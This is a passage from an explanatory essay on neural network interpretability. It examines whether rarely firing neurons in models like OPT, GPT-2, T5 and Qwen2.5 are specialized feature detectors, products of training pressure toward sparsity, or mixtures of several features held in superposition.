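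If the explanation is right, single neurons can be detectors where concepts are few, but concepts outnumber neurons in the later layers. A rarely firing neuron in the last quarter of the network would then be a poor candidate for a detector, even if it fired as rarely as a token detector in the first quarter.

### Could a dead neuron be a detector?

The many dead neurons are a problem for the detector account because they detect nothing in the corpus. Voita and colleagues argue that if these neurons respond to patterns too rare to appear in the test data, they further support the idea that models assign neurons to specific concepts.

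Such rare patterns are possible. OPT's training data contained about 180 billion tokens, 9,000 times as many as the 20 million in the test. A neuron that fires once per 100 million tokens would fire about 1,800 times on the training data, which might be enough to learn something from. But it would have an 82% chance of never firing in the test.

The numbers fit poorly with the paper's own explanation, though. A layer in which 70% of neurons are dead has about 25,800 dead neurons, while no layer has detectors for more than about 1,500 tokens. If shallow patterns are few and neurons plentiful, many neurons should have nothing to detect. There are enough rare phrases to give all 25,800 neurons something to detect, but if those phrases count as shallow patterns, the patterns are not few.

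A dead neuron never fires on the test corpus, so its selectivity is undefined and its coverage is zero for every feature in the corpus. If it later fires on some unusual phrase, it looks like a detector of that phrase, but if it stays silent, it may still be a detector of an even rarer one. No test corpus can refute the claim that a dead neuron is a specialized detector if the supposed phrase can always be rarer, so silence alone can't support that claim either.

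Other tests could refute it, at least for particular neurons. The most direct would be to run the finished model on its own training data. A neuron that never fires on that data cannot be detecting any pattern in it. The test would need only the first half of the layers and no backward pass, so it would take at most about a sixth of the computation used in training. That is a lot for OPT-66B but manageable for the smaller models.

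An easier test is to enlarge the corpus in steps and examine the dead neurons that begin to fire. If they are detectors of rare patterns, the first firings of each neuron should all fall on one word, phrase or subject. A neuron whose first ten firings fall on ten unrelated tokens is not such a detector.

The existing corpus could also provide evidence if researchers recorded pre-activations. Voita and colleagues recorded only whether each neuron was active, which discards how close an inactive neuron came to firing. A detector of a rare chemical name should come closest to firing on similar names. If a neuron's highest pre-activations fall on unrelated tokens and are all far below zero, it probably doesn't detect anything in particular.

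For some neurons the weights alone could settle the matter. In most OPT models, a normalization step before each MLP layer gives the input vector a fixed length of √*d*, where *d* is the number of dimensions in the residual stream. With the step's learned scaling and offset folded into *w* and *b*, the pre-activation can never exceed

‖*w*‖ × √*d* + *b*

For OPT-66B, *d* is 9,216 and √*d* is 96, so a neuron whose bias is below −96‖*w*‖ cannot fire on any input. This condition is very strict, because *w* · *x* typically varies by only about ‖*w*‖ if the input has no strong directions. Most dead neurons would probably not meet it. Failing to meet it doesn't show that a neuron ever fires in practice, because the input that would activate it may never occur in text.

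Until someone runs tests like these, it is safer not to count dead neurons as evidence that rarely firing neurons are specialized detectors. The 5,351 token detectors are good evidence for that claim on their own.

### Neurons that recur in independently trained models

If a neuron detects a real feature of text, another model trained on the same text might develop a neuron for the same feature. A neuron that fires only because of its random starting weights would have no counterpart in the other model. Gurnee and colleagues used this idea to find interpretable neurons without deciding in advance which features to look for.

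They took five copies of GPT-2 medium that differed in their random starting weights. For each neuron in the first copy, they computed the correlation between its activations and those of every neuron in each other copy, over 100 million tokens, and kept the highest value for each copy. They repeated this after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer of the other copies, to see how well a neuron would match by chance. The score for each neuron is

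excess correlation = average over the other copies of (best match among real neurons − best match among mixed neurons)

If a neuron's best correlations average 0.80 with real neurons and 0.25 with mixed ones, its excess correlation is 0.55. A neuron counts as universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, though the paper notes that no principled threshold exists. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons qualified, which is 1.27%, although the paper gives 1.23%. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small.

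Universal neurons fit the detector account well. Besides their large negative biases and low firing rates, they tend to have larger weights than other neurons in the same layer, and pre-activations with higher skew and kurtosis. GPT-2's training penalized large weights, so neurons that still have them are presumably useful.

A neuron with two distinct states should show high skew and kurtosis in *w* · *x*. In the earlier example, where a feature raises *w* · *x* by 8 standard deviations, a feature present on 1% of tokens produces a skew of about 2.4 and a kurtosis of about 17, compared with 0 and 3 for a normal distribution. But both values fall as the feature becomes rarer. For a feature present on one token in 10,000, the skew is only 0.05 and the kurtosis 3.4. These statistics will therefore identify detectors of moderately rare features but can miss detectors of very rare ones.

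Gurnee and colleagues found that most of the universal neurons had clear interpretations. They wrote several hundred automated tests, each measuring how much of the variation in a neuron's activation a label such as "contains a digit" could explain. The most common kind of universal neuron responds to one word or part of a word, and these occur mainly in the first two layers. For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, there are neurons that respond most strongly to the letter itself and less strongly to tokens that begin with it. Other neurons respond to a comma in the previous token, to negation, or to places in Canada, Japan or Latin America.

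Some of these features are common. For example, some neurons detect plural nouns, which appear in almost every paragraph of English, so these neurons have to fire often. Universal neurons tend to have lower firing rates, but individual ones can differ greatly from this trend.

The most frequently firing neurons mostly have low excess correlations, which is also consistent with the detector account. However, about 99% of all neurons in GPT-2 medium fall below the 0.5 threshold for universality, so it is not unusual for a group to consist mainly of non-universal neurons.

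A neuron that recurs across models may still respond to more than one thing. Gurnee and colleagues were surprised to find many near-duplicate universal neurons within a single model. One explanation they consider is that these neurons all respond to a common feature, but each also responds to its own set of rarer features. They compared the neurons' weights and found very few literal duplicates. They take this as some support for that explanation, but also for the idea that several imperfect detectors of one feature work better together.

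Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, tracked universal neurons through training in five copies of GPT-2 small. The share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.74% a quarter of the way through training to 5.71% at three quarters. Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, rising to over 90% in the last two layers. This stability makes it less likely that universal neurons are temporary by-products of learning.

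The same study raises a problem for the second half of the usual inference, that specialized neurons take no part in general computation. Setting all the universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions far more than setting all the others to zero, even though the others made up about 95% of the total. The gap is surprisingly large, so ideally another group would reproduce it before anyone relies on it. Nandan and colleagues did not measure firing rates, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the rarely firing universal neurons were the ones that mattered.

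### "Detectors fire rarely" and its converse

The evidence from GPT-2 supports the claim that recurring, interpretable neurons tend to fire rarely. Inferring that a neuron is a detector from its low firing rate requires the converse, that rarely firing neurons tend to be detectors. The first claim can be true without the second if rarely firing neurons greatly outnumber detectors, just as most professional basketball players are tall even though very few tall people play professionally.

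The size of the gap follows from the counts. The share of rarely firing neurons that are universal is

(share of universal neurons that fire rarely) × (share of all neurons that are universal) ÷ (share of all neurons that fire rarely)

The fifth of GPT-2 medium's neurons that fire least often contains about 19,660 neurons. The assumption most favorable to the detector account is that this group includes all 1,253 of the model's universal neurons. Even then, only about 6% of the group would be universal. If the group included only 60% of the universal neurons, the share would be just under 4%. Universal neurons are more common in GPT-2 small, where the most favorable assumption gives 21%.

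A neuron can be a detector without recurring in other models, so the 6% is not an upper limit on the share of detectors. For example, one copy of GPT-2 might detect a rare surname with a single neuron while another spreads the detection across ten. But if 80% of the lowest fifth were detectors, that would be about 15,700 neurons in GPT-2 medium, and at least 14,400 of them would not be universal.

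The statistics of the other neurons do little to support this reply. Their pre-activations are usually close to normally distributed, so these neurons can fire rarely just because the upper tail of the distribution extends above zero, without any distinct event behind the firing. The tokens in that tail may still have something in common, and detectors of very rare features could also look nearly normal. But finding those detectors would require examining what makes the neurons fire, because firing rates don't distinguish them from neurons that fire only because of the tail.

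With a stricter cutoff, it might be more accurate to say that rarely firing neurons are detectors. If detectors are concentrated among neurons that fire on fewer than one token in 10,000, the share of detectors in that group could be much higher than in the fifth of neurons with the lowest firing rates. The GPT-2 results do not settle this, because they compare the firing rates of universal and non-universal neurons and do not give the share of detectors at each firing rate.

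### Recurring neurons in larger models

A defender of the detector account could also argue that GPT-2 is too small to be a fair test. Larger models have more neurons to devote to individual features, so the proportion of detectors might rise. The best evidence on this, from Dravid and colleagues, is mixed. They studied language models in the GPT-2, Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5 families, with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters and between 40,000 and 2 million neurons.

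The researchers match neurons between models from different families. They run both models on the same text, about 10 million tokens, and compute the correlation between every pair of neurons across the two models. They keep a pair only if each neuron is the other's best match, and they call the matched neurons "Rosetta neurons". The rule sets no minimum correlation, so they checked it by shuffling the text positions in one of the models. After the shuffle, only about 20 to 100 pairs met the rule, and the number no longer grew steadily with model size.

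With the text properly aligned, the number of Rosetta neurons grew with model size as a power law, *c* × *N*^α, where *N* is the number of neurons and α was roughly 0.5 to 0.7. Because α is below 1, Rosetta neurons make up a smaller share of the neurons in larger models. With α = 0.6, a model with 50 times as many neurons has about 10 times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share is about a fifth as large. If Rosetta neurons are a fair sample of detectors, larger models have more detectors, but a randomly chosen neuron is less likely to be one.

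Dravid and colleagues offer a theoretical model of why this happens. They rank features by importance, meaning how much a clean representation of the feature would improve the model's predictions, and assume that importance falls off as *r*^(−β), where *r* is the feature's rank and β is greater than 1. Each feature has an isolation score *s*, which compares the variation that the feature causes in its best neuron with the variation from everything else. A network has a limited total of isolation to distribute, proportional to its number of neurons, and each extra unit given to the same feature is worth less than the last. The best distribution is

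*s*(*r*) = (*r*₀ / *r*)^β − 1 for features ranked above a cutoff *r*₀, and zero for the rest

where *r*₀ grows in proportion to *N*^(1/β). To see what this implies, let β = 2 and let the total isolation equal the number of neurons. A network with 10,000 neurons then has a cutoff of 101. The tenth most important feature gets an isolation score of 101, while the hundredth gets 0.02 and is hopelessly mixed with others. A network with a million neurons has a cutoff of 1,001, and the score of the hundredth feature rises to 99. A hundredfold increase in neurons has brought a tenfold increase in features with any isolation at all.

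The theory explains how clean detectors and heavily mixed neurons can coexist in the same network, and why the two groups move further apart as networks grow. But it does not support inferring that a neuron is a detector because it rarely fires. A feature's importance depends partly on how often it occurs, so other things being equal, common features get clean neurons first and the rarest ones get them last or never. On this theory, the features that would produce the lowest firing rates are the least likely to have neurons of their own, unless they are unusually useful when they occur. The authors describe the theory as simple and say that the effect has yet to be derived from training.

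### Selectivity without firing rates

The theory predicts that Rosetta neurons become more selective as models grow, and Dravid and colleagues report that they do. In language models, they measure selectivity from a neuron's output, not from the share of its firings that fall on one feature. They compare the neuron's output vector with the vector that the model uses to score each token in its vocabulary, and calculate the kurtosis of these similarities. High kurtosis means that the neuron's output strongly affects a small set of tokens and leaves most others almost unchanged. Average kurtosis rose with model size for Rosetta neurons in Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, and stayed near zero for other neurons.

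This measure comes entirely from the weights, so it doesn't show how often a neuron fires or what makes it fire. A neuron that fired on half of all tokens would still have a high kurtosis if it affected only the probability of a closing bracket. A perfect detector of German might slightly raise the probability of thousands of German words, so its kurtosis could be low. The result shows that recurring neurons have increasingly focused effects, as one would expect if they are becoming better detectors, but it doesn't connect those effects to low firing rates.

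In a separate analysis, they collected the 20 passages that most strongly activated each Rosetta neuron and sorted them by type of text. Relative to their share of the corpus, code and mathematics made up more of these passages in larger models than in smaller ones. Random non-Rosetta neurons showed no such shift. All the Pythia models were trained on the same data, so the larger ones had not seen more code. However, a neuron that fires on 0.1% of 10 million tokens fires 10,000 times, and the 20 strongest cases may not resemble the other 9,980.

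The most impressive result concerns a neuron in Pythia-6.9B that responds to JavaScript. The researchers tested it on CodeSearchNet, a public collection of functions in six programming languages, of which JavaScript makes up about 6%. They ranked every function by the neuron's average activation and took functions from the top until they had about 16 million tokens, the size of the JavaScript portion. This selection matched the true JavaScript functions with an F1 score of 0.98, compared with 0.06 for a random selection. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1.

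They also trained GPT-2 further on each selection and measured its perplexity on new JavaScript code. Perplexity fell to 3.02 with the neuron's selection, about as low as the 3.01 reached with the correct labels. With a random selection it was 3.59.

The comparison neuron came from the same layer but was not a Rosetta neuron. A language model had also labeled its strongest activations as JavaScript. Its F1 score was 0.09, barely better than chance, and it responded to a wider range of web-related code, such as PHP. The two neurons appeared to have the same specialty but differed more than tenfold in how well they identified JavaScript. The study doesn't report either neuron's firing rate, so it can't show whether firing rates would have revealed this difference.

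The JavaScript test is also easier to pass than the one for OPT's token detectors. It averages activations over whole functions, so a JavaScript function can rank highly even if the neuron is inactive on many of its tokens. The collection contains only code, so firing on recipes or court rulings wouldn't lower the neuron's score. The result is strong evidence that the neuron is specialized, but the test measures how well it separates JavaScript from five other languages, not how selective it is on text in general.

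### How far the evidence reaches newer models

The OPT and GPT-2 findings are best treated as results about older models. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and OPT from 2022, and neither uses the gated neurons that are now standard. The figure of more than 70% dead neurons has no direct equivalent in a gated model, because the count would depend on the threshold used.

The newest family that Dravid and colleagues examined is Qwen2.5, in sizes up to 32 billion parameters. Its neurons are gated, and the main trends held: the number of Rosetta neurons grew more slowly than the total number of neurons, their output vectors became more focused, and their strongest activations shifted toward code and mathematics. The researchers did not count dead neurons in Qwen2.5 or apply the two-sided token test to it, so their study provides evidence that some of its neurons specialize, but not that the rarely firing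 ones do. All the language models in the study were base models, without the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

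## The case that training and architecture make neurons fire rarely

According to the training account, ordinary training makes most neurons inactive on most inputs, whether or not the data contain anything for them to detect. A low firing rate would then be normal for a trained neuron, and only weak evidence that any particular neuron is a specialized feature detector.

### From half of the neurons to a few percent

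A new network has random weights, so a neuron's pre-activation is about as likely to be positive as negative, and a ReLU neuron fires on about half of all tokens. Li and colleagues tracked the share of neurons active on each token while they trained T5-Base on web text. The share fell quickly at the beginning and then stayed fairly stable. By the end, it averaged 2.7%, or about 83 of the 3,072 neurons in a layer. The densest layer averaged 12.0% and the sparsest 1.1%.

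The change affected most neurons. In the first encoder layer of a trained T5-Base, about 93.5% of neurons fired on less than 10% of tokens. In BERT, the average pre-activation was zero before training and soon became negative. The same happened when GELU replaced ReLU, so the shift does not depend on an activation function that returns exact zeros.

Larger models were sparser. In a version of T5 with 32 layers, many of the middle layers had less than 1% of their neurons active, while every layer of the shallower versions stayed above 1%. Widening the MLP layers also reduced the percentage of active neurons, although the number of active neurons rose. Voita and colleagues argue that larger models are sparser because they have more room for dedicated neurons, but an advocate of the training account could reply that most of the extra neurons are surplus and training turns them off.

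### Training on random data

To separate the two explanations, Li and colleagues trained networks on data after removing its meaningful structure. They used vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and a collection of 14 million images in about 21,000 classes. If sparse firing came from features in the data, the share of active neurons should have stayed near 50%.

| Control | Images | Labels | Active neurons after training |
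|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | Real | 50%, 70% or 100% replaced at random | Under 10% in every layer |
| Random images | Random pixels | Unchanged | Under 10% in every layer |
| Unlimited random data | Random pixels, never repeated | Random | About 10% to 20% in the middle layers |

Replacing up to 70% of the labels with random ones made the network sparser. When all the labels were random, the early layers became sparser than in normal training and the later ones denser. Random images had a similar effect. With unlimited random data, the first four layers were sparser than normal, but the middle layers were considerably denser.

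The first two controls don't rule out the detector account. Their training sets were fixed, so the network could still memorize which label went with which image. A neuron that fires on a handful of images might help store those memories, which would make it a detector of a kind. Unlimited random data prevents such memorization because no image appears twice and no pattern in the pixels helps to predict a label. Training on this data still lowered firing rates in the middle layers from about 50% to between 10% and 20%, but training on natural images lowered them further. The structure of the data may therefore account for part of the sparsity in these layers.

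Smaller experiments show why useless data might make neurons stop firing. Li and colleagues also trained networks with a single hidden layer on handwritten digits and on random substitutes. With unlimited random data, almost no hidden neurons remained active and the networks guessed at chance. When labels are unrelated to the images, the best prediction is the same for every image, so a neuron whose activity varies between images only adds error. These networks are sparse because their neurons are useless, but that is unlikely to be the main reason for sparsity in a working language model.

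All these controls used images rather than text. A comparable test for language might train a model on tokens drawn at random with the frequencies of ordinary English. Li and colleagues also counted only how many neurons fired in the random-data networks, and did not examine what the remaining firings had in common. The controls therefore show that sparse firing does not require meaningful features, but not that sparse neurons in a language model fail to detect any.

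### Why early training pushes activations down

Li and colleagues prove that the first training step tends to lower every positive activation. Their proof for squared error is only a few lines long.

Take a network whose last step adds up the output vectors *v*_i of its ReLU neurons, each multiplied by its activation *a*_i. The target is a vector *y*, and the loss is half the squared distance between the output and the target:

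loss = ½ ‖*a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … − *y*‖²

Before training, the output vectors are random. Suppose that they average zero, that different neurons' vectors are uncorrelated, and that none of them depends on *y*. When we expand the square and average over the random vectors, every product of two different vectors vanishes. What remains is

expected loss = ½ (‖*y*‖² + *a*₁² E‖*v*₁‖² + *a*₂² E‖*v*₂‖² + …)

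where E denotes the average. Each active neuron makes the expected loss larger, since a random vector is as likely to point away from the target as toward it and adds its own length to the error either way. The slope of the expected loss with respect to activation *a*_k is

*a*_k × E‖*v*_k‖²

which is positive whenever the neuron is active. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so it tends to reduce the activation. If E‖*v*_k‖² is 1, an activation of 2 has a slope of 2 and an activation of 0.5 has a slope of 0.5, so the strongest activations get the strongest push. A ReLU neuron that is silent on the example gets no push in either direction, which makes the process lopsided.

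The theorem also covers cross-entropy, the loss that language models normally use. But it applies only at initialization, because the averaging requires output vectors to be independent of the target, and one training step breaks that independence. Gradient descent with step size η changes *v*_k by η*a*_k(*y* − output), which shifts the neuron's output vector slightly toward the targets of the examples on which it fired. When a similar target comes up again, this alignment pushes the activation up. From then on, training pushes the activation down on inputs where the neuron's output is unhelpful and up where it helps, and the proof doesn't establish which effect is larger.

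The share of active neurons in T5 kept falling for some time after the first step, as one would expect if the early pressure persists. The theorem is also limited to the last layer, as Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*. The theorem gives a good reason for activity to fall from 50% at the very start, but it can't predict that the average will settle near 3%.

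### OPT-350M and the effects of architecture

Comparing models in the OPT family helps show how much architecture matters. Most of them normalize the residual stream's values before each attention or MLP block, but the 350-million-parameter model normalizes them after each block. Voita and colleagues found that this model has no dead neurons. They also found that it lacks the neurons seen in other OPT models that fire mostly on a few tokens or short phrases, though it does have neurons that respond to position.

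OPT-350M lacks the dead neurons and token detectors found in both the smaller 125-million-parameter model and the larger ones, which suggests that the features of English alone are not enough to produce them. Voita and colleagues conclude that seemingly minor implementation details can strongly affect how interpretable a model's neurons are. But they compare only one unusual model with the others. They did not retrain it with the normalization moved, which would show whether the placement caused the difference, and they do not propose a mechanism.

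The comparison also partly supports the detector account. Dead neurons and sparse triggering occur together across the OPT family, and OPT-350M has neither. An architecture that encourages sparse firing may also let a model dedicate single neurons to single words. Architecture would then explain why only some models have detectors, and rarely firing neurons in those models could still be detectors.

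In a more controlled example, Li and colleagues trained two copies of a larger T5 model, one of which lacked the residual connection around the MLP in its seventh encoder layer, so that the layer's output replaced the running vector instead of adding to it. Removing the connection greatly changed how the share of active neurons in that layer developed during training, and slightly changed the shares in the other layers.

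In some architectures, neurons still fire often after training. MLP-Mixer, an image network without attention, has one set of MLPs that combines information across patches and another that processes each patch separately. After training, more than half of the activations in the first set were still above zero. The researchers suggest this may be because those layers have only 384 neurons. BERT with tanh activations was also not sparse, and it was less accurate. Tanh turns strongly negative pre-activations into values near −1 instead of zero, so they do not turn the neuron off.

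### Neurons that die during training

Training can permanently turn off a neuron that uses ReLU. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (Tasou, Mpakos and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the dying ReLU problem. An update can change a neuron's weights so that its pre-activation is negative on every input. The neuron then always outputs zero and stops contributing to learning.

A ReLU neuron that has stopped firing on every input tends to stay silent because ReLU is flat below zero. A small change to the neuron's weights leaves its output at zero, so the gradient for those weights is zero and doesn't update them. Weight decay, which shrinks weights a little at every step, doesn't help either. Multiplying *w* and *b* by 0.99 also multiplies *w* · *x* + *b* by 0.99, so a negative number stays negative. The neuron can fire again only if its inputs change, which may happen while earlier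 layers are still learning.

Leaky ReLU gives negative inputs a small slope, so a silent neuron still receives a learning signal. Swish and GELU also have a slope for negative inputs, but it approaches zero when the input is very negative. Swish's slope is about −0.09 at −3 and −0.0004 at −10, so a gated neuron whose gate input is always far below zero may learn very slowly.

The dead neurons in the other OPT models might detect patterns too rare to appear in the test corpus, or they might have died in training, in which case they detect nothing. Neither the survey nor the OPT study measures how many neurons died in training. Dying in training also doesn't by itself explain why the dead neurons are in the first half of the network or why larger models have more of them. A ReLU layer doesn't always have dead neurons, since the first layer of T5-Base had none.

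The mechanism is a poor explanation for neurons that still fire occasionally. A neuron that fired on one in 10,000 of OPT's 180 billion training tokens would have received a learning signal about 18 million times. Whatever first made the neuron fire rarely, it would have learned after that only from the few inputs that still activated it.

### Noise and large steps

Later researchers have looked for a pressure that continues throughout training. In *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022) attribute it to noise. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates each update from a small random sample of the data, which makes the updates noisy. When the steps are large, the weights bounce between the sides of a valley in the loss, and the loss stops falling for a while. The noise is proportional to the loss, so it stays strong during this phase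 and slowly changes the network.

For a network with one hidden ReLU layer, they conjecture that this noise favors neurons that fire on as few training examples as possible. Changing a neuron's input weights affects the output only on examples where the neuron fires. The gradient of the output with respect to those weights is *a*_j*x* on these examples, where *a*_j is the neuron's output weight and *x* is the input, and zero on the others. The noise tends to shrink the total size of these gradients, and a neuron that fires less often tends to contribute less to that total.

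The mathematical support comes from diagonal linear networks, which multiply each input value *x*_i by two learned numbers *u*_i and *v*_i and add up the results. In these networks, noise drives the product *u*_i*v*_i to zero for inputs that the simplest solution does not use. Andriushchenko and colleagues conjecture that this result extends to ordinary networks, and they support the conjecture with experiments on networks of increasing complexity. Li and colleagues also found that larger learning rates gave sparser activations in networks with one hidden layer.

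Applying this to language models takes some care, because they are rarely trained with plain SGD. Li and colleagues could not train T5 effectively with it. They trained image networks with both SGD and Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight, and Adam produced similar or greater sparsity. The effect is therefore not limited to SGD, but the theory of SGD's noise may not apply to Adam.

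The theory also limits how rarely neurons should fire. The need to fit the data stops the gradients from shrinking to zero, so neurons should keep firing where this helps with the task. This is close to the detector account, because pressure from noise would remove only the unnecessary firings.

### Flat minima

Other theories relate sparsity to flat minima, which are settings of the weights where small changes hardly increase the loss. SGD tends to find them because its noise pushes the weights out of sharper minima. In a 2023 paper, *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness*, Peng argued that sparsity is a step toward making a network robust to small changes in its weights and hidden values.

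The 2026 paper by Peng and colleagues gives an exact equation. Consider a ReLU layer that processes one token, and let *g* be the rate at which the loss changes with a neuron's activation. The gradient on the neuron's input weights is *g* times the input *x* if the neuron fires and zero otherwise. Its squared length is therefore *g*²‖*x*‖² or zero. Adding up the neurons and averaging over the training data gives

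average number of active neurons = (average squared gradient on the layer's input weights) ÷ (average of *g*²‖*x*‖² over all firings)

Suppose the squared gradients in a layer add up to 12 on the average token, and each active neuron contributes 4. Then three neurons are active. If the total later rises to 24 and each active neuron now contributes 24, only one is active.

Peng and colleagues prove that the numerator equals augmented flatness, their measure of how sharply the loss curves. Lower values mean a flatter region. When a network processes many tokens with the same weights, the equation holds for an equivalent network that gives each token its own copy of the weights.

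They measured both parts of the ratio while training vision transformers on two image datasets. The numerator rose, so by this measure the networks moved into sharper regions. But the denominator rose faster, and the share of active neurons fell. A preference for flat minima may have limited the numerator's growth, but activity could not have fallen unless the denominator grew. Late in training on the larger dataset, ImageNet-1K, activity rose again. The researchers suspect that the scaling weights in the normalization layers had shrunk, which would reduce ‖*x*‖.

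Unlike the theorem for initialization, the equation holds in every layer and at every training step, because it is an accounting identity. It would hold for a network made entirely of perfect token detectors and for one whose neurons fired on unrelated tokens, so it can't be used to decide between the detector and training accounts. A larger *g*² means that each firing matters more to the loss, which might be because neurons have become better detectors or because the computation is divided among fewer of them.

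The practical results support the training account more clearly. Guided by the equation, Peng and colleagues made three changes to the architecture: they added separate bias vectors to the tokens entering each MLP, set a minimum for the normalization layers' scaling weights, and replaced ReLU with a function whose slope increases with the input. These changes improved sparsity after training by at least 36% in relative terms, both on ImageNet-1K and on C4, the web text that Li and colleagues used. The features in C4 were the same with and without the changes, so the share of neurons that fire can't depend on the text alone.

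Another experiment used activation functions with a flat stretch at a height other than zero. After training on images, at least 70% of the slopes were zero in most of the network's MLP blocks, but at least 70% of the activations were nonzero in most layers. These networks also had some of the architectural changes, which strengthen the effect. The result suggests that training favors states in which a neuron doesn't react to small changes in its input. With ReLU, a neuron is in such a state only when its output is zero, so a low firing rate may partly reflect where the activation function is flat.

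### Training data and activation function

The strongest evidence about language models comes from Luo and colleagues, who measured the share of active neurons as they trained models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They used the error-based threshold described earlier, which allows perplexity to rise by 1%. In ReLU models, the active share *A* fell as the amount of training data *D* grew, while in SiLU models it rose:

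- ReLU: *A*(*D*) = e^(*b* − *cD*^α) + *A*₀
- SiLU: *A*(*D*) = *A*₀ − *c* / *D*^α

Here *A*₀ is the share that the curve approaches with unlimited data, and the researchers fitted *b*, *c* and α separately to each model. They confirmed the ReLU trend in a model with 2.4 billion parameters trained on almost 800 billion tokens, whose estimated *A*₀ was 6.48%.

More data raised the average firing rate in SiLU models and lowered it in the other kind, yet the two kinds performed about equally well on downstream tasks. These opposite trends are hard to reconcile with treating firing rate as a measure of specialization. If rarer firing meant more specialized neurons, SiLU models would become less specialized as they learned, with no clear harm to their performance.

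Luo and colleagues nonetheless suggest that developers could use the active share to monitor specialization. The active share keeps changing after the loss has nearly leveled off, which they take as a sign that neurons are still specializing. But they did not test what individual neurons responded to. They found similar distributions of firing rates in models of different sizes and assumed that the neurons therefore specialize in similar ways.

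The shape of the model also affected sparsity. In ReLU models with 0.1 billion parameters, the limiting share rose steadily with the ratio of the residual stream's width to the number of layers, up to a ratio of about 114, then fluctuated around 8%. Deeper, narrower models were therefore sparser, which agrees with the effect of depth in T5.

Model size mattered little when the model's proportions stayed similar. From 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, the limit rose by 1.7 percentage points in ReLU models and fell by 2.7 points in SiLU models. This differs from the finding that larger T5 models are sparser, but the experiments are hard to compare. Li and colleagues counted every positive activation and changed depth or MLP width separately. Luo and colleagues ignored weak activations and kept the model's proportions roughly constant.

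Szatkowski and colleagues found that in larger versions of newer gated models, activations vary along fewer independent directions relative to the number of neurons. They interpret this as greater redundancy, which would help explain why larger versions tolerate higher sparsity. If many neurons carry overlapping information, a model can do without a large share of them on any given token, even if none is a dedicated detector.

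### Which inputs still make a neuron fire

A defender of the detector account can accept nearly all of this evidence. A pressure toward inactivity explains how many neurons are inactive, but not which inputs each neuron still responds to. Suppose the firings of the OPT-66B neuron that responds to forms of "weather" were moved to randomly chosen tokens. Its firing rate and the average number of active neurons in its layer would stay the same, so a theory that predicts only the number of firings would fit both cases equally well. But the neuron's selectivity would fall from at least 95% to the base rate of those words, a tiny fraction of a percent.

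The token detectors in OPT therefore need an explanation beyond a general pressure against firing. Training may provide one, since it strengthens a neuron's response to inputs where its output helps and weakens its response to others. But the inputs where its output helps need not share a single feature. A neuron could come to respond to one word, or to several unrelated phrases that benefit from a similar correction to the model's prediction.

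The training account still weakens the inference from a low firing rate to specialization. Suppose that 5% of the neurons in T5-Base's first layer are specialized detectors, and that all of these detectors fire on less than 10% of tokens. About 93.5% of the layer's neurons fire that rarely, because training has made almost all of them do so. Learning that a neuron fires on less than 10% of tokens therefore raises the probability that it is a detector from 5% to only 5.3%.

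This argument is weaker at lower firing rates. Only about 1% of the neurons in that layer, or roughly 31, fire on 1% of tokens or fewer, and a pressure that affects the whole layer does not explain why these neurons fire so much less often than the rest. They might be detectors of rare words, or they might have drifted close to the point where a ReLU neuron dies. Examining the tokens on which they fire might help distinguish these possibilities, which can't be done from firing rates alone.

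## The case that a rarely firing neuron can mix several features

If every name, phrase and topic counts as a feature, text contains far more features than a model has neurons. According to the mixing account, unrelated features therefore share neurons, and sharing causes the least interference when the features are rare. A neuron could then be silent on 99.8% of tokens and still respond to twenty unrelated features.

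### Why rare features can share

In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. The combinations overlap, so the presence of one feature can look like a faint trace of others, an effect called interference.

*Toy Models of Superposition* examines when a network gains from accepting interference. Its simplest networks compress a list of feature values *x* into a smaller number of dimensions and then try to restore it:

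- compression: *h* = *Wx*
- restoration: *x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Each feature *i* has its own vector *W*_i, a column of *W*. If only feature *i* is present, with a value of 1, the network reconstructs any other feature *j* as ReLU(*W*_i · *W*_j + *b*_j). The correct value is zero, and the network outputs zero if *W*_i · *W*_j is negative, or small enough for a negative bias to cancel it. Features can therefore share dimensions with little error as long as they occur one at a time.

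When several features are present at once, their interference adds up. If five independent features are each present on 20% of inputs, then 39% of the inputs with at least one feature have two or more. That share falls to 20% if each feature is present on 10% of inputs, and to 0.02% if each is present on 0.01%.

With five features and two dimensions, the network kept only the two most important features when all five were always present. When each feature was present on 20% of inputs, the network represented four of them, and at 10% it represented all five.

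Rarity also makes a feature less worth representing. In another experiment, the researchers started with five equally important features, each present on 5% of inputs, and made one of them rarer. The other four took over some of its space, and once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution left it out.

### Dedicated and shared neurons in a toy network

The researchers added a ReLU to the compressed layer so they could study neurons rather than dimensions. They gave the network ten features of decreasing importance and five neurons, and varied how often the features occurred. Each network they display had the lowest loss of 1,000 they trained.

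| Share of inputs on which each feature is present | Neurons with one feature | Shared neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | none |
| 20% to 50% | 3 | 2, for three features |
| 15% | 2 | 3, for five features |
| 12% | 1 | 4, for six features |
| 5% to 8% | none | 5, for eight features |
| 4% or less | none | 5, for all ten features |

In the last row, each feature corresponds to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form exactly ten pairs, one for each feature, so each neuron responds to four features. If each feature is present on 4% of inputs, such a neuron fires on about 15% of them. A dedicated neuron in the first row fires on at least 50%. Between the first row and the last, firing rates fell and mixed neurons replaced all the dedicated ones. Within a single network, though, a mixed neuron tends to fire more often than a dedicated one, because it responds to several equally common features.

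The experiment can't show which neurons would be mixed in a network whose features range from very common to very rare. The paper also says that the hidden ReLU's only purpose in this task is to restrict the network, and that it is very unclear which results carry over to real models.

### Twenty features and a firing rate of 0.2%

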